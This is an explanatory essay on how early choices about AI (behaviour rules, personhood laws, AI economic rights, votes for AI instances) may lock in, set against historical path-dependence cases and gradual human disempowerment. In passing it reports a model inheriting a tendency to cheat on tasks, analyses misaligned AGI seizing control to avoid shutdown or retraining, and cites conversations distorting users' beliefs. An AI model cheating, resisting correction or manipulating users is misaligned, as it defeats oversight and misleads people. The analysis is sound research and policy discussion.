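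Company rules about how AI systems behave may also last longer than the companies intend. OpenAI writes its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, for at most three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its equivalent for Claude to change. But Tillman (2026) argues in *Stickiness in AI behavioral design* that future models may inherit the rules through training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations.

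A habit of denying any inner life could spread from early models to later ones, because developers train new models partly on text written by earlier ones. In one experiment that Tillman describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then trained a second model on its reasoning from only the attempts in which it hadn't cheated. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat. Models may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI online. Jedlička calls early choices that leave lasting traces in later models "foundational imprints". Tillman thinks developers can correct narrow habits fairly easily with new training data, but he expects broad attitudes to be harder to change.

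Inside a company, changing the rules means getting lawyers, safety researchers, engineers and executives to agree again. The old rules have also been used in billions of conversations, so the staff know where they fail. Tillman is most concerned about a fast intelligence explosion in which a model's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make, so they might carry the old rules over to each new model. After 8 to 13 doublings, rules written for the first model would govern one 250 to 8,000 times as intelligent. The staff could ask the AI system to rewrite the rules, but that would be very risky if they suspected it was misaligned.

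Users and software developers come to depend on how an AI model behaves. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Businesses also build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests, and would have to rebuild it if the refusals changed. This dependence exists only for current uses of AI, and the most important uses may not have begun.

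Public expectations can preserve good rules as well as bad ones. For example, if everyone expects AI systems to be politically impartial, a company that made its system loyal to one politician would face protests. Similarly, if people grow up with AI systems that call themselves tools, they may suspect a trick when a new one asks for better treatment.

Tillman calls the period before such expectations form "wet cement", and gives what models say about their own nature as a possible example. He thinks that period may already be passing. He recommends that companies write and test alternative rules in advance so they can switch quickly. We don't yet know how strong any of these forces are, and developers have already changed their models' behaviour many times.

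### Training away the evidence

Someone who wanted to correct a mistake about digital minds would need evidence of it, but developers control one obvious source, which is what the systems say about themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two commercial pressures that shape these statements. Customers who want a companion will pay for an AI system that acts as if it has feelings, whether or not it does. Companies that want to avoid awkward questions can train a system to deny having feelings, or to say that it enjoys serving people.

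Training a system to deny having experiences destroys information about whether it has them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has experiences. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it will claim to have them. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance that it will, because it learned to write from people who constantly describe their feelings. A claim to have experiences then raises the probability that the system has them from 20% to 33%, and the absence of a claim lowers it to about 8%. Either response is weak evidence. But if the developer has trained the system to deny having experiences regardless of the truth, its denial leaves the probability at 20%.

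Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that developers would train digital minds not to ask for rights. The public might then never hear such claims, which would remove much of the pressure for reform. The median respondent expected that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights. During a technology explosion, most of the industry might already exist by then.

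Developers can also shape what a system wants. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* compares AI companies in a fast transition to AGI to someone hiring humanity's entire future workforce from a wider range of personalities than people have ever had. If a company trained its systems to want to serve, they might sincerely say that they wanted to, so asking whether they consented would be of little use.

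Researchers can look inside models instead of relying on the models' output. In April 2026 a team at Anthropic reported finding representations of emotions inside its model that affect the model's behaviour. The team cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything. Training could alter these internal patterns too. But a developer could keep copies of each model from before it learned to describe itself, which would at least let later researchers compare the versions.

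### Protections, property and votes

Some decisions about status would be much easier to reverse than others, and welfare protections are the easiest. A company that lets a model leave abusive conversations can remove the feature in its next update, and if the model felt nothing, the only loss is some inconvenience to users. Refusing protection is harder to put right because nobody can undo past suffering. Deletion doesn't have to be permanent, since a company that keeps a copy of the model and its memories can run the system again later.

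Welfare rules could still do harm if they got in the way of safety work. Safety researchers monitor models, alter their memories and shut them down, all of which might harm a digital mind. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey were divided on whether safety and welfare would mostly conflict or support each other. Some worried that if people concerned only with safety wrote the first rules, those rules would neglect digital minds and later AI systems would inherit the neglect.

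Economic rights are harder to withdraw, because property accumulates. An AI system that earned $2,000 a month and cost $10 to run could save 99.5% of its income. By the time a legislature tried to withdraw its rights, the system might employ people, owe them money and pay lobbyists. But if anyone can copy the system freely, and a thousand equally good copies compete for each job, wages will fall towards the $10 that each costs to run, and most of the gains will go to whoever owns the computers. Governments could reduce the danger of a mistake by capping what AI systems may own or by granting economic rights for a fixed period.

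The vote would be the hardest to take back, since the new voters could help to decide whether they kept it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. An instance is one running copy of a system. Consider a country with 150 million human voters, slightly fewer than voted in the US presidential election of 2024. It gives the vote to a million AI instances, whose number then doubles every week. If all of them oppose losing the vote, this is how many of the human voters would have to support repeal in a referendum:

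| Weeks after the grant | AI voters | Human voters needed for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | just over 50% |
| 3 | 8 million | 53% |
| 5 | 32 million | 61% |
| 6 | 64 million | 71% |
| 7 | 128 million | 93% |
| 8 | 256 million | impossible |

If 60% of human voters regretted the decision, they would have less than five weeks to reverse it. Instances of different systems might disagree, which would give these voters more time, but copies of a single system would probably vote alike.

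A company could also create voters just for the election. If an instance cost $1 an hour to run and needed an hour to vote, 150 million votes would cost $150 million, or about 1% of what candidates, parties and other groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. At $10 an hour, the votes would still cost less than a tenth of that.

Legislators could make all copies of a system share one vote, so that digital minds couldn't gain votes by copying themselves. That seems fair on the day of copying, but after ten years of separate lives the copies might reasonably claim to be different people. A parliament could instead reserve a tenth of its seats for digital minds. This would limit their power over everyone else, but the minds that copied themselves fastest could still win all of those seats.

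Denying votes to digital minds that deserve them can also last. Human voters who benefited from cheap digital labour would have little reason to share power with the workers, who would have no vote. But humans could still grant the vote later, whereas in the example they could no longer withdraw it after eight weeks without the new voters' consent.

### The first laws and company policies

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to declare that AI systems can't be conscious or to deny them legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws. The early bills were mainly about rights for animals and nature, and included AI almost as an afterthought. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood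 to include the rights and obligations of companies as well as individuals.

Newer bills are mostly about AI. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. WIRED's *People Marrying Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Missouri Senate passed a similar bill, but a House committee unanimously voted it down, and its sponsor is working on another version. Some Democrats also support the idea. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

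Many of these bills have nearly identical wording. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer report on them, finds evidence of coordination between states and almost no organised opposition. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and share a list of 11 things that can't be persons, including the weather.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost writes that each law barring AI personhood closes the question permanently. That seems too strong, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law by majority vote. The laws also have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood as cases arise. But none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review, so legislators would have to reopen the question on their own initiative.

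Rost's best evidence that such laws could have wider effects is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funds to promote gun control. The amendment didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is imperfect, since the AI laws don't restrict research money. But if officials started treating the question as settled, even a much shorter gap in research could matter during an intelligence explosion. Rost suggests giving Oklahoma's bill a ten-year expiry date, or requiring a review whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. As with other AI laws, a review triggered by new findings would suit fast progress better than a fixed date.

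AI companies have chosen different defaults. Anthropic, which calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain", began a research programme on model welfare in 2025. That year it also let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models to avoid confident claims about whether they were conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that developers shouldn't build AI that seems conscious. Anthropic's measures are cheap and easy to reverse, and keeping old models preserves the systems and evidence about them. But the measures are voluntary, and the company could drop them under commercial pressure.

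Religious leaders are also shaping what people expect. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are instruments and not persons (InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026)). He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also said the "most urgent" need was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice (Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026)). His remarks give well over a billion Catholics a position on AI personhood, which many of them had probably never considered, though they don't bind any legislature.

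### Would economic rights keep the peace?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the best-known practical argument for AI rights, which doesn't depend on consciousness. It starts from the possibility that AGI systems will have goals people don't want them to have. If people can shut down or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has little to lose by trying to seize control. People who understand this have a reason to disable the system before it tries. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

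"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the basic economic rights that companies already have: to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then trade, so both would lose something valuable if they fought. The paper argues that a right not to be harmed would do little to prevent such a conflict.

Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to each side, and a surprise attack would gain 5 units at once but end the trade. If trade has a 90% chance each year of continuing into the next, it will last ten years on average and be worth 10 units, which is more than an attack would gain. If the chance is 70%, trade is worth only 3.3 units, so attacking is the better choice. This is a problem in a fast takeoff, because AI systems might expect that within a year or two they would no longer want anything people could sell them. Economic rights therefore seem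 most likely to keep the peace when AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but will still need people for a long time.

If AI systems owned property, courts could also fine them for what they did, even when it's hard to prove that any particular person was at fault. Salib and Goldstein therefore see economic rights as the foundation for all later regulation of AGI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the same rights could make it easier for AI systems to take over, since they would start from a stronger position.

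Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that giving AI systems almost any right would lead to others until humans had lost control. They argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even conscious systems would lack the single, lasting subject that makes a human a person, especially now that many copies work together in swarms. They want a human in control of every AI system, a register of systems, and records of decisions that a court can read. They also want developers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which would avoid the dilemma if their theory of which designs can be conscious is right.

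Giving an entity one right doesn't always lead to giving it others. Companies have owned property for centuries and still can't vote, although American companies can spend unlimited amounts on political advertising. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can split up to suit the problem. Maritime courts, for instance, can hear a claim against a ship itself without implying that the ship should have a vote. AI Frontiers recommends narrow bans, such as one on AI voting, instead of laws that rule out every kind of legal status.

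AI systems may first acquire economic rights through company law. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself. According to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. The four state bans don't address whether a company can operate without people in charge, and other states generally let Delaware companies do business with their residents, so one state could set the default for much of the country. If thousands of these companies had human employees, customers and creditors by the time Congress considered the matter, closing them would hurt many people, regardless of the effect on the AI systems.

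## How long early choices have lasted in history

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how choices become harder to change as people come to depend on them, mostly using cases much older than AI. Some of those choices have outlasted their original purpose by two centuries, while others ended soon after someone made a serious effort to change them.

### Keyboards, railways and coal wagons

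Many early choices last because of increasing returns, where an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in the 1980s, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains the models with tables of payoffs. In the simplest one, people arrive one at a time and choose between techniques A and B. For some people, A is initially worth 10 and B is worth 8, and for the others these values are reversed. Every ten people who adopt a technique add 1 to its value for later adopters. Once A has over 20 more adopters than B, A is worth more even to people who would otherwise prefer B, so everyone chooses A from then on. Early luck decides the result, as in the urn model, but here one technique takes the whole market.

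Neither technique is better overall in that model, so the outcome isn't a mistake, but in Arthur's other version it can be. There, technique A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After 90 adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first person gets more from A and chooses it, as does everyone after, so nobody ever tries B.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that someone who owned B could pay people to adopt it. In this example, payments totalling about 63 to the first 20 adopters would be enough, and the owner could earn that back by charging the next 20 or so a higher price. This works only if somebody knows early that B will turn out better and can profit from it. Nobody owns a fairer rule for dividing asteroids or treating digital minds, so such payments would help less with those choices.

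The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop them from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and competitors were soon selling typewriters that didn't jam and had more sensible layouts. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

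David thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on a rival layout, Dvorak, gained enough speed to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. They report in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the rival layout, apparently ran the Navy experiments himself, and that the experiments measured the two groups of typists differently. A more careful government test in the 1950s retrained ten typists on Dvorak. They needed over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speeds, and then improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY.

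Puffert thinks both sides have a point. Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY to win, but they seem right that switching isn't worthwhile. They cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%, and the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence doesn't require a market failure and doesn't always cause one. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a small early lead can last for more than a century, but poor evidence that societies get stuck with serious mistakes, because it is at most a minor mistake.

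The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the small size of British coal wagons in 1915. By one estimate that Puffert reports, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But no single owner could fix the problem, because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, railways were legally required to carry these wagons or pay compensation, and the savings were small until most wagons had been changed. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War, and then they soon disappeared.

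Governments can sometimes organise a switch without owning anything. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, when, after four years of preparation, the whole country moved to the right early one Sunday morning.

### Critical junctures

Arthur also imagined drivers on an island who gradually settle on one side of the road because of small chance events. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, point out that politicians and generals had more influence on which side Europeans drove on. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent.

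Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture, a term used in political science, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. They judge a juncture's importance partly by how long its effects last compared with the juncture itself. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year.

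They also consider how much the juncture changed the odds. If P₁ is the outcome's lowest probability just before or during the juncture, P₂ its probability afterwards, T₁ the length of the juncture and T₂ the time from its end until the outcome, their score is:

(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

Under Capoccia and Kelemen's formula, a two-year crisis that raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 60%, a century before it happens, scores 1.3. If the crisis only raises the probability from 90% to 95%, it scores 0.2, because the outcome was already very likely. If the first crisis has the same effect on an outcome a million years later instead of a century later, its score rises only to 4.3, because the logarithm limits the effect of time. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, but the formula is a useful reminder that anyone who calls the first years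 after AGI critical has to show both that the outcome was still open and that it would last.

A critical juncture can also end without change. Several European democracies between the world wars came close to collapse but survived, partly because their leaders made good decisions. Researchers who start from a lasting change and look back for its origin will miss cases like these, as well as changes that soon faded. If people reversed 5% of the remaining choices every year, about six out of 1,000 would survive for a century, and historians would probably write mostly about those six.

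### Forced labour, river towns and bombed cities

Economists measure persistence more directly by comparing places that were alike until a policy or event affected only some of them. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a system of forced labour that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia had to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts under this system with exempt districts along a stretch of its boundary where altitude, ethnicity and earlier taxes were about the same on both sides. In 2001, households on the forced-labour side consumed about 25% less. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among their children.

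Dell traces this mainly to land and roads. Spain discouraged large private estates in the forced-labour districts because estate owners would have competed for the same workers. Elsewhere, estate owners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. The effect outlasted both the forced labour and the estates, which were gone by the end of the 1970s, because small farmers still use the roads.

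The consumption estimate is uncertain. In Dell's most flexible model, limited to households in districts within 50 km of the boundary, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% less consumption to 10% more. The evidence on stunting, from about 100,000 children within the same distance, is somewhat stronger.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that grew up where rapids forced traders to unload their boats and carry the goods overland. Canals and railways ended the need for this in the 19th century. In 1880, the average county at the rapids had 13.1% of all the water-transport jobs along its river, and by 1930 it had 2.6%. But the towns didn't shrink relative to other places, and some, such as Richmond, Virginia, are now large cities. Old houses don't explain why the towns lasted, since they have a smaller share of them than other places do. Bleakley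 and Lin think people want to live and work near other people, and the rapids only determined which of many similar sites they would gather at.

Japanese cities seem to give the opposite result. Allied bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities during the Second World War. Yet the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that a typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years. Bleakley and Lin suggest that geography may explain the difference, because some sites in Japan suit a city much better than others, while many places along a flat southern river would do equally well.

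The bombing of Hiroshima also left people's expectations intact, because everyone still knew where the city was. So even a huge shock may not permanently change where people live if the reasons for the old pattern survive. A small advantage can last if several patterns would work equally well. Likewise, early choices about AI should last longest where several outcomes would be about equally stable, as with the legal standards for mining the Moon.

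The economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that the results of many studies of persistence are far less certain than reported. Places near each other tend to be alike, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. If a researcher studies 100 villages in ten valleys, and all the villages in a valley are identical, there are only ten independent observations. The true margin of error is then about three times what a naive calculation gives, and a result that looked overwhelming could easily be due to chance. Kelly took 27 published studies and replaced the historical cause with random patterns in which nearby places were similar. In most of the studies, the random patterns commonly explained the modern data better than the real history did. In a 2020 follow-up, Kelly found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half after simple checks for geographical trends.

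Defenders of this research answer that good studies rely on more than a correlation between an old map and a new one. Researchers can show that the places were alike beforehand and trace the effect over the intervening years, as Dell did with records of estates from 1689 and 1940. This is a reasonable defence of the best studies, but Kelly found that studies with more careful designs did no better overall. Journals also have less reason to publish papers finding that an old boundary made no difference, so the published results probably exaggerate how common persistence is.

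### Constitutions and slavery

Constitutions are a closer comparison to the plans people worry about with AI, because the people who write them want to bind their successors. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found that about half had ended within 19 years and only about a fifth could be expected to last 50. If the risk were the same for every constitution at every age, one in 5,700 would last 237 years, as the US Constitution has. Countries had adopted fewer than 1,000 in total, so the US Constitution's survival probably isn't just luck.

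Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, fairly easy to amend and written with help from many groups. (The US Constitution is an exception, since it is short and very hard to amend.) Most long-lived constitutions have therefore survived by changing, but AI enforcement could make a constitution last by preventing changes to it. Treaties can also last. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, though few countries have yet had much to gain by breaking it.

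Until 1808, the US Constitution did not allow amendments to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. The rule held, and Congress's ban took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Slavery ended only in 1865, after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

The abolition of slavery, which had existed for thousands of years, was one of the largest reversals in history. Traders shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. France abolished slavery in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. Brazil abolished it in 1888 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. Even after Britain decided to end slavery, its slave owners were powerful enough to obtain £20 million in compensation,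 about 40% of the government's yearly spending, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

The abolition of slavery shows that a very old institution with rich defenders can end. But in each case of abolition, people whom the slave owners didn't control were able to campaign, vote or fight. In Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves by revolt and then defeated Napoleon's army. MacAskill argued in a 2022 book that abolition might easily never have happened, while others think industrialisation would have ended slavery sooner or later. If MacAskill is right, the worldwide ban on slavery is a lasting result of choices that could have gone the other way.

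### Wages and factory laws in Britain

People often use the Industrial Revolution as a model for how AI might affect work. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Wages fell by about 23% relative to output per worker in the first period and had recovered a little over half of that loss by 1900. Other historians think wages started rising earlier, so the delay may have been shorter than in Allen's figures.

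Laws to protect factory workers also came slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. In 1802 and 1819, Parliament passed laws to limit children's work in cotton mills, but it didn't pay anyone to inspect the mills, and owners mostly ignored the limits. The Factory Act of 1833, passed 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened, barred children under nine from most textile mills and created four paid inspectors to enforce the law. Parliament didn't pass a ten-hour day for women and teenagers until 1847.

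Britain's Parliament had plenty of time to restrict child labour. Output per worker was growing by only about 0.6% a year, and legislators had heard detailed evidence about child labour long before the Factory Act of 1833. But mill owners had influence in Parliament, and most working men couldn't vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Early choices can therefore take generations to correct, even when technology changes slowly, if the people who would benefit from the correction have little power.

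### What carries over to an AI-driven transition

Capoccia and Kelemen's comparison of a legacy's length with the length of the juncture shows how far the claims about AI go beyond these cases:

| Choice | Time it took | How long its effects last | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 2 years (1787–1789) | 237 years so far | about 120 |
| Boundary of forced labour in Peru | 5 years (1573–1578) | 427 years, to Dell's latest data | about 85 |
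| QWERTY keyboard | about 10 years (mid-1880s to mid-1890s) | about 130 years so far | 13 |
| A takeoff that settles the next million years | 2 years | 1 million years | 500,000 |

Written history is only about 5,000 years old, so it couldn't contain an example like the last one, and the lack of examples is weak evidence that such a thing is impossible. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to notice recurring patterns, without assuming that AI will repeat any of them.

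Choices last when people build other things around them, as typists did with their training and Peruvian farmers did with their roads. This pattern should carry over to an industrial explosion, when companies, banks and armies could build much more around an early decision about AI in a few years than people built around QWERTY in decades.

How often people reversed past choices is a less reliable guide to how long choices made during an intelligence explosion would last. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, which explains how to study critical junctures, treats the end of a legacy as something that "inevitably must occur at some point". That has been a safe assumption so far, but no past ruler had soldiers who couldn't disobey or advisers who never aged. If AI supplied them, we could infer little about how long the new regime would last from the 19-year life of a typical constitution.

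Some rulers have wanted permanence. China's First Emperor planned in 221 BC for his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, and he had books burned that might encourage people to prefer the past. Rebels overthrew the dynasty 15 years after he founded it. By contrast, the Spanish officials who drew the boundary in Peru wanted silver, and they didn't plan for it to affect the region's roads in the 21st century, as it did. An unfair first rule about AI-run companies or digital minds could likewise last for a century by accident, even without new technology. Keeping one ruler's values in force for a million years would require someone to deliberately achieve the permanence the First Emperor sought, using technology he didn't have.

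## Whether a slower transition leaves more room for correction

A slow takeoff should leave more time to correct mistakes than a fast one. Suppose a government needs three years to try a policy, measure the results and revise it. It could complete ten rounds of this during a thirty-year takeoff, but none during a two-year one. If each round has a 30% chance of exposing a particular flaw, ten rounds have a 97% chance of exposing it.

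More countries and companies could also keep up. If AI capability doubled every two years, a seven-month lead would make the leader only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. Thirty years would include at least seven US presidential elections and leave enough time to negotiate difficult treaties. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973, but it took effect only in 1994, partly because they disagreed about who should profit from seabed mining. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was unusually quick but still took effect more than three years after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

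In a slower transition, AI advice could improve before people made the largest decisions. Officials could compare ten years of an AI adviser's forecasts with what happened before trusting it to help divide the resources of space. In a two-year takeoff, they might have to rely on a model with a record of a few weeks.

### The slow takeoff that Christiano expected

Christiano gave the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at a job, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but still very useful, so AI should be transforming the economy well before AGI arrives. In the slow takeoff he described, output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. He thought that getting a year ahead of everyone else in such a world would be about as hard as inventing aeroplanes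 thirty years early.

Even this "slow" takeoff could be over within several years, so it would leave much less room for correction than a transition over decades. Christiano now expects a faster takeoff and, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Would institutions slow AI down anyway?

The transition might be slow even without a pause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the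 internet.

If they are right, the economy will change at a speed closer to that of the institutions that have to correct it. But slow institutions delay reforms as well as new technology, so Kapoor and his co-authors want to change institutions, not just rely on them to slow the transition. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

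Their argument is most reassuring about industries where a company needs someone else's consent. A drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. Institutions therefore do less to slow the contest over the leading project. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research alone, because expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first tests. But AI can greatly speed up a company's research by doing the parts that are easy to check.

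### Losing influence without a decision to reverse

Britain's delay in protecting children in its mills shows that people can have plenty of time and not use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even slow progress in AI could lead to something worse, the permanent loss of human control over the future, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to work without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need them to work.

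The process would start with companies replacing workers with AI, since those that didn't would lose business to those that did. This could begin before the technology was ready. For example, if students expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the AI. As people earned less, companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

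Governments would also stop depending on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they would have less reason to keep them educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but ministers would depend on AI to write and interpret laws that few people could understand.

Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. A mostly harmless early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

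Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If the government taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people would come to rely on the government for money as it stopped needing their taxes. A public wealth fund could therefore make citizens rich and still leave them with little influence.

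A later government couldn't restore people's influence by reversing one decision, because the loss would have come from thousands of people each making a sensible choice to use AI. Anyone who went back to human workers would fall behind. Suppose one company keeps people in charge and grows 8% a year, while a rival of the same size hands its decisions to AI and grows 10%. After fifty years, the company run by people is 40% as large as its rival. Slower AI progress would give both companies more time, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to automate.

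If competition produced this result in every possible history, the result wouldn't be path dependent. Early choices matter here only if people could have agreed to limit the competition while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose some first steps, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

### Would people notice in time?

Jedlička expects people to resist such changes and borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but think companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it and governments would use AI to predict and prevent unrest.

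Both could be right about different stages. Workers can strike while employers still need them, so the opposition Jedlička expects is most likely to succeed early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Suppose people's influence falls 3% a year, and they can reverse the decline only while they still have at least half their original influence. They then have about 23 years to act, but no single year's loss looks alarming, and nothing marks the year when it becomes too late.

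People may also lose the skills they need to take back control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes officials who see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more decisions to AI. They get less practice making these decisions, until they can no longer tell when the AI is wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence about individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case, which could give users false beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.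 Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it.

These patterns seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Their results also concern private life more than political power, and they point out that losing a skill is often harmless, as with people who navigate by GPS instead of the stars. The users' ratings are the most worrying result, because a company that trains AI to please its users could increase their dependence without meaning to.

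Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence directly. Governments could track AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. A slow transition would make these figures much more useful, since people would have years to respond to a bad trend.

### The four choices at two speeds

A slower transition would probably help most with control of the leading project. Rivals would stay close, and armies would remain mostly human for long enough to make rules about military AI. But if a government replaced its soldiers with AI one unit at a time over thirty years, officers might never see an obvious moment to refuse. Slow progress would also give dictatorships time to catch up. Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could then shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. Anyone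 who thinks the present leaders would use their power much better than their rivals will see this as a serious drawback.

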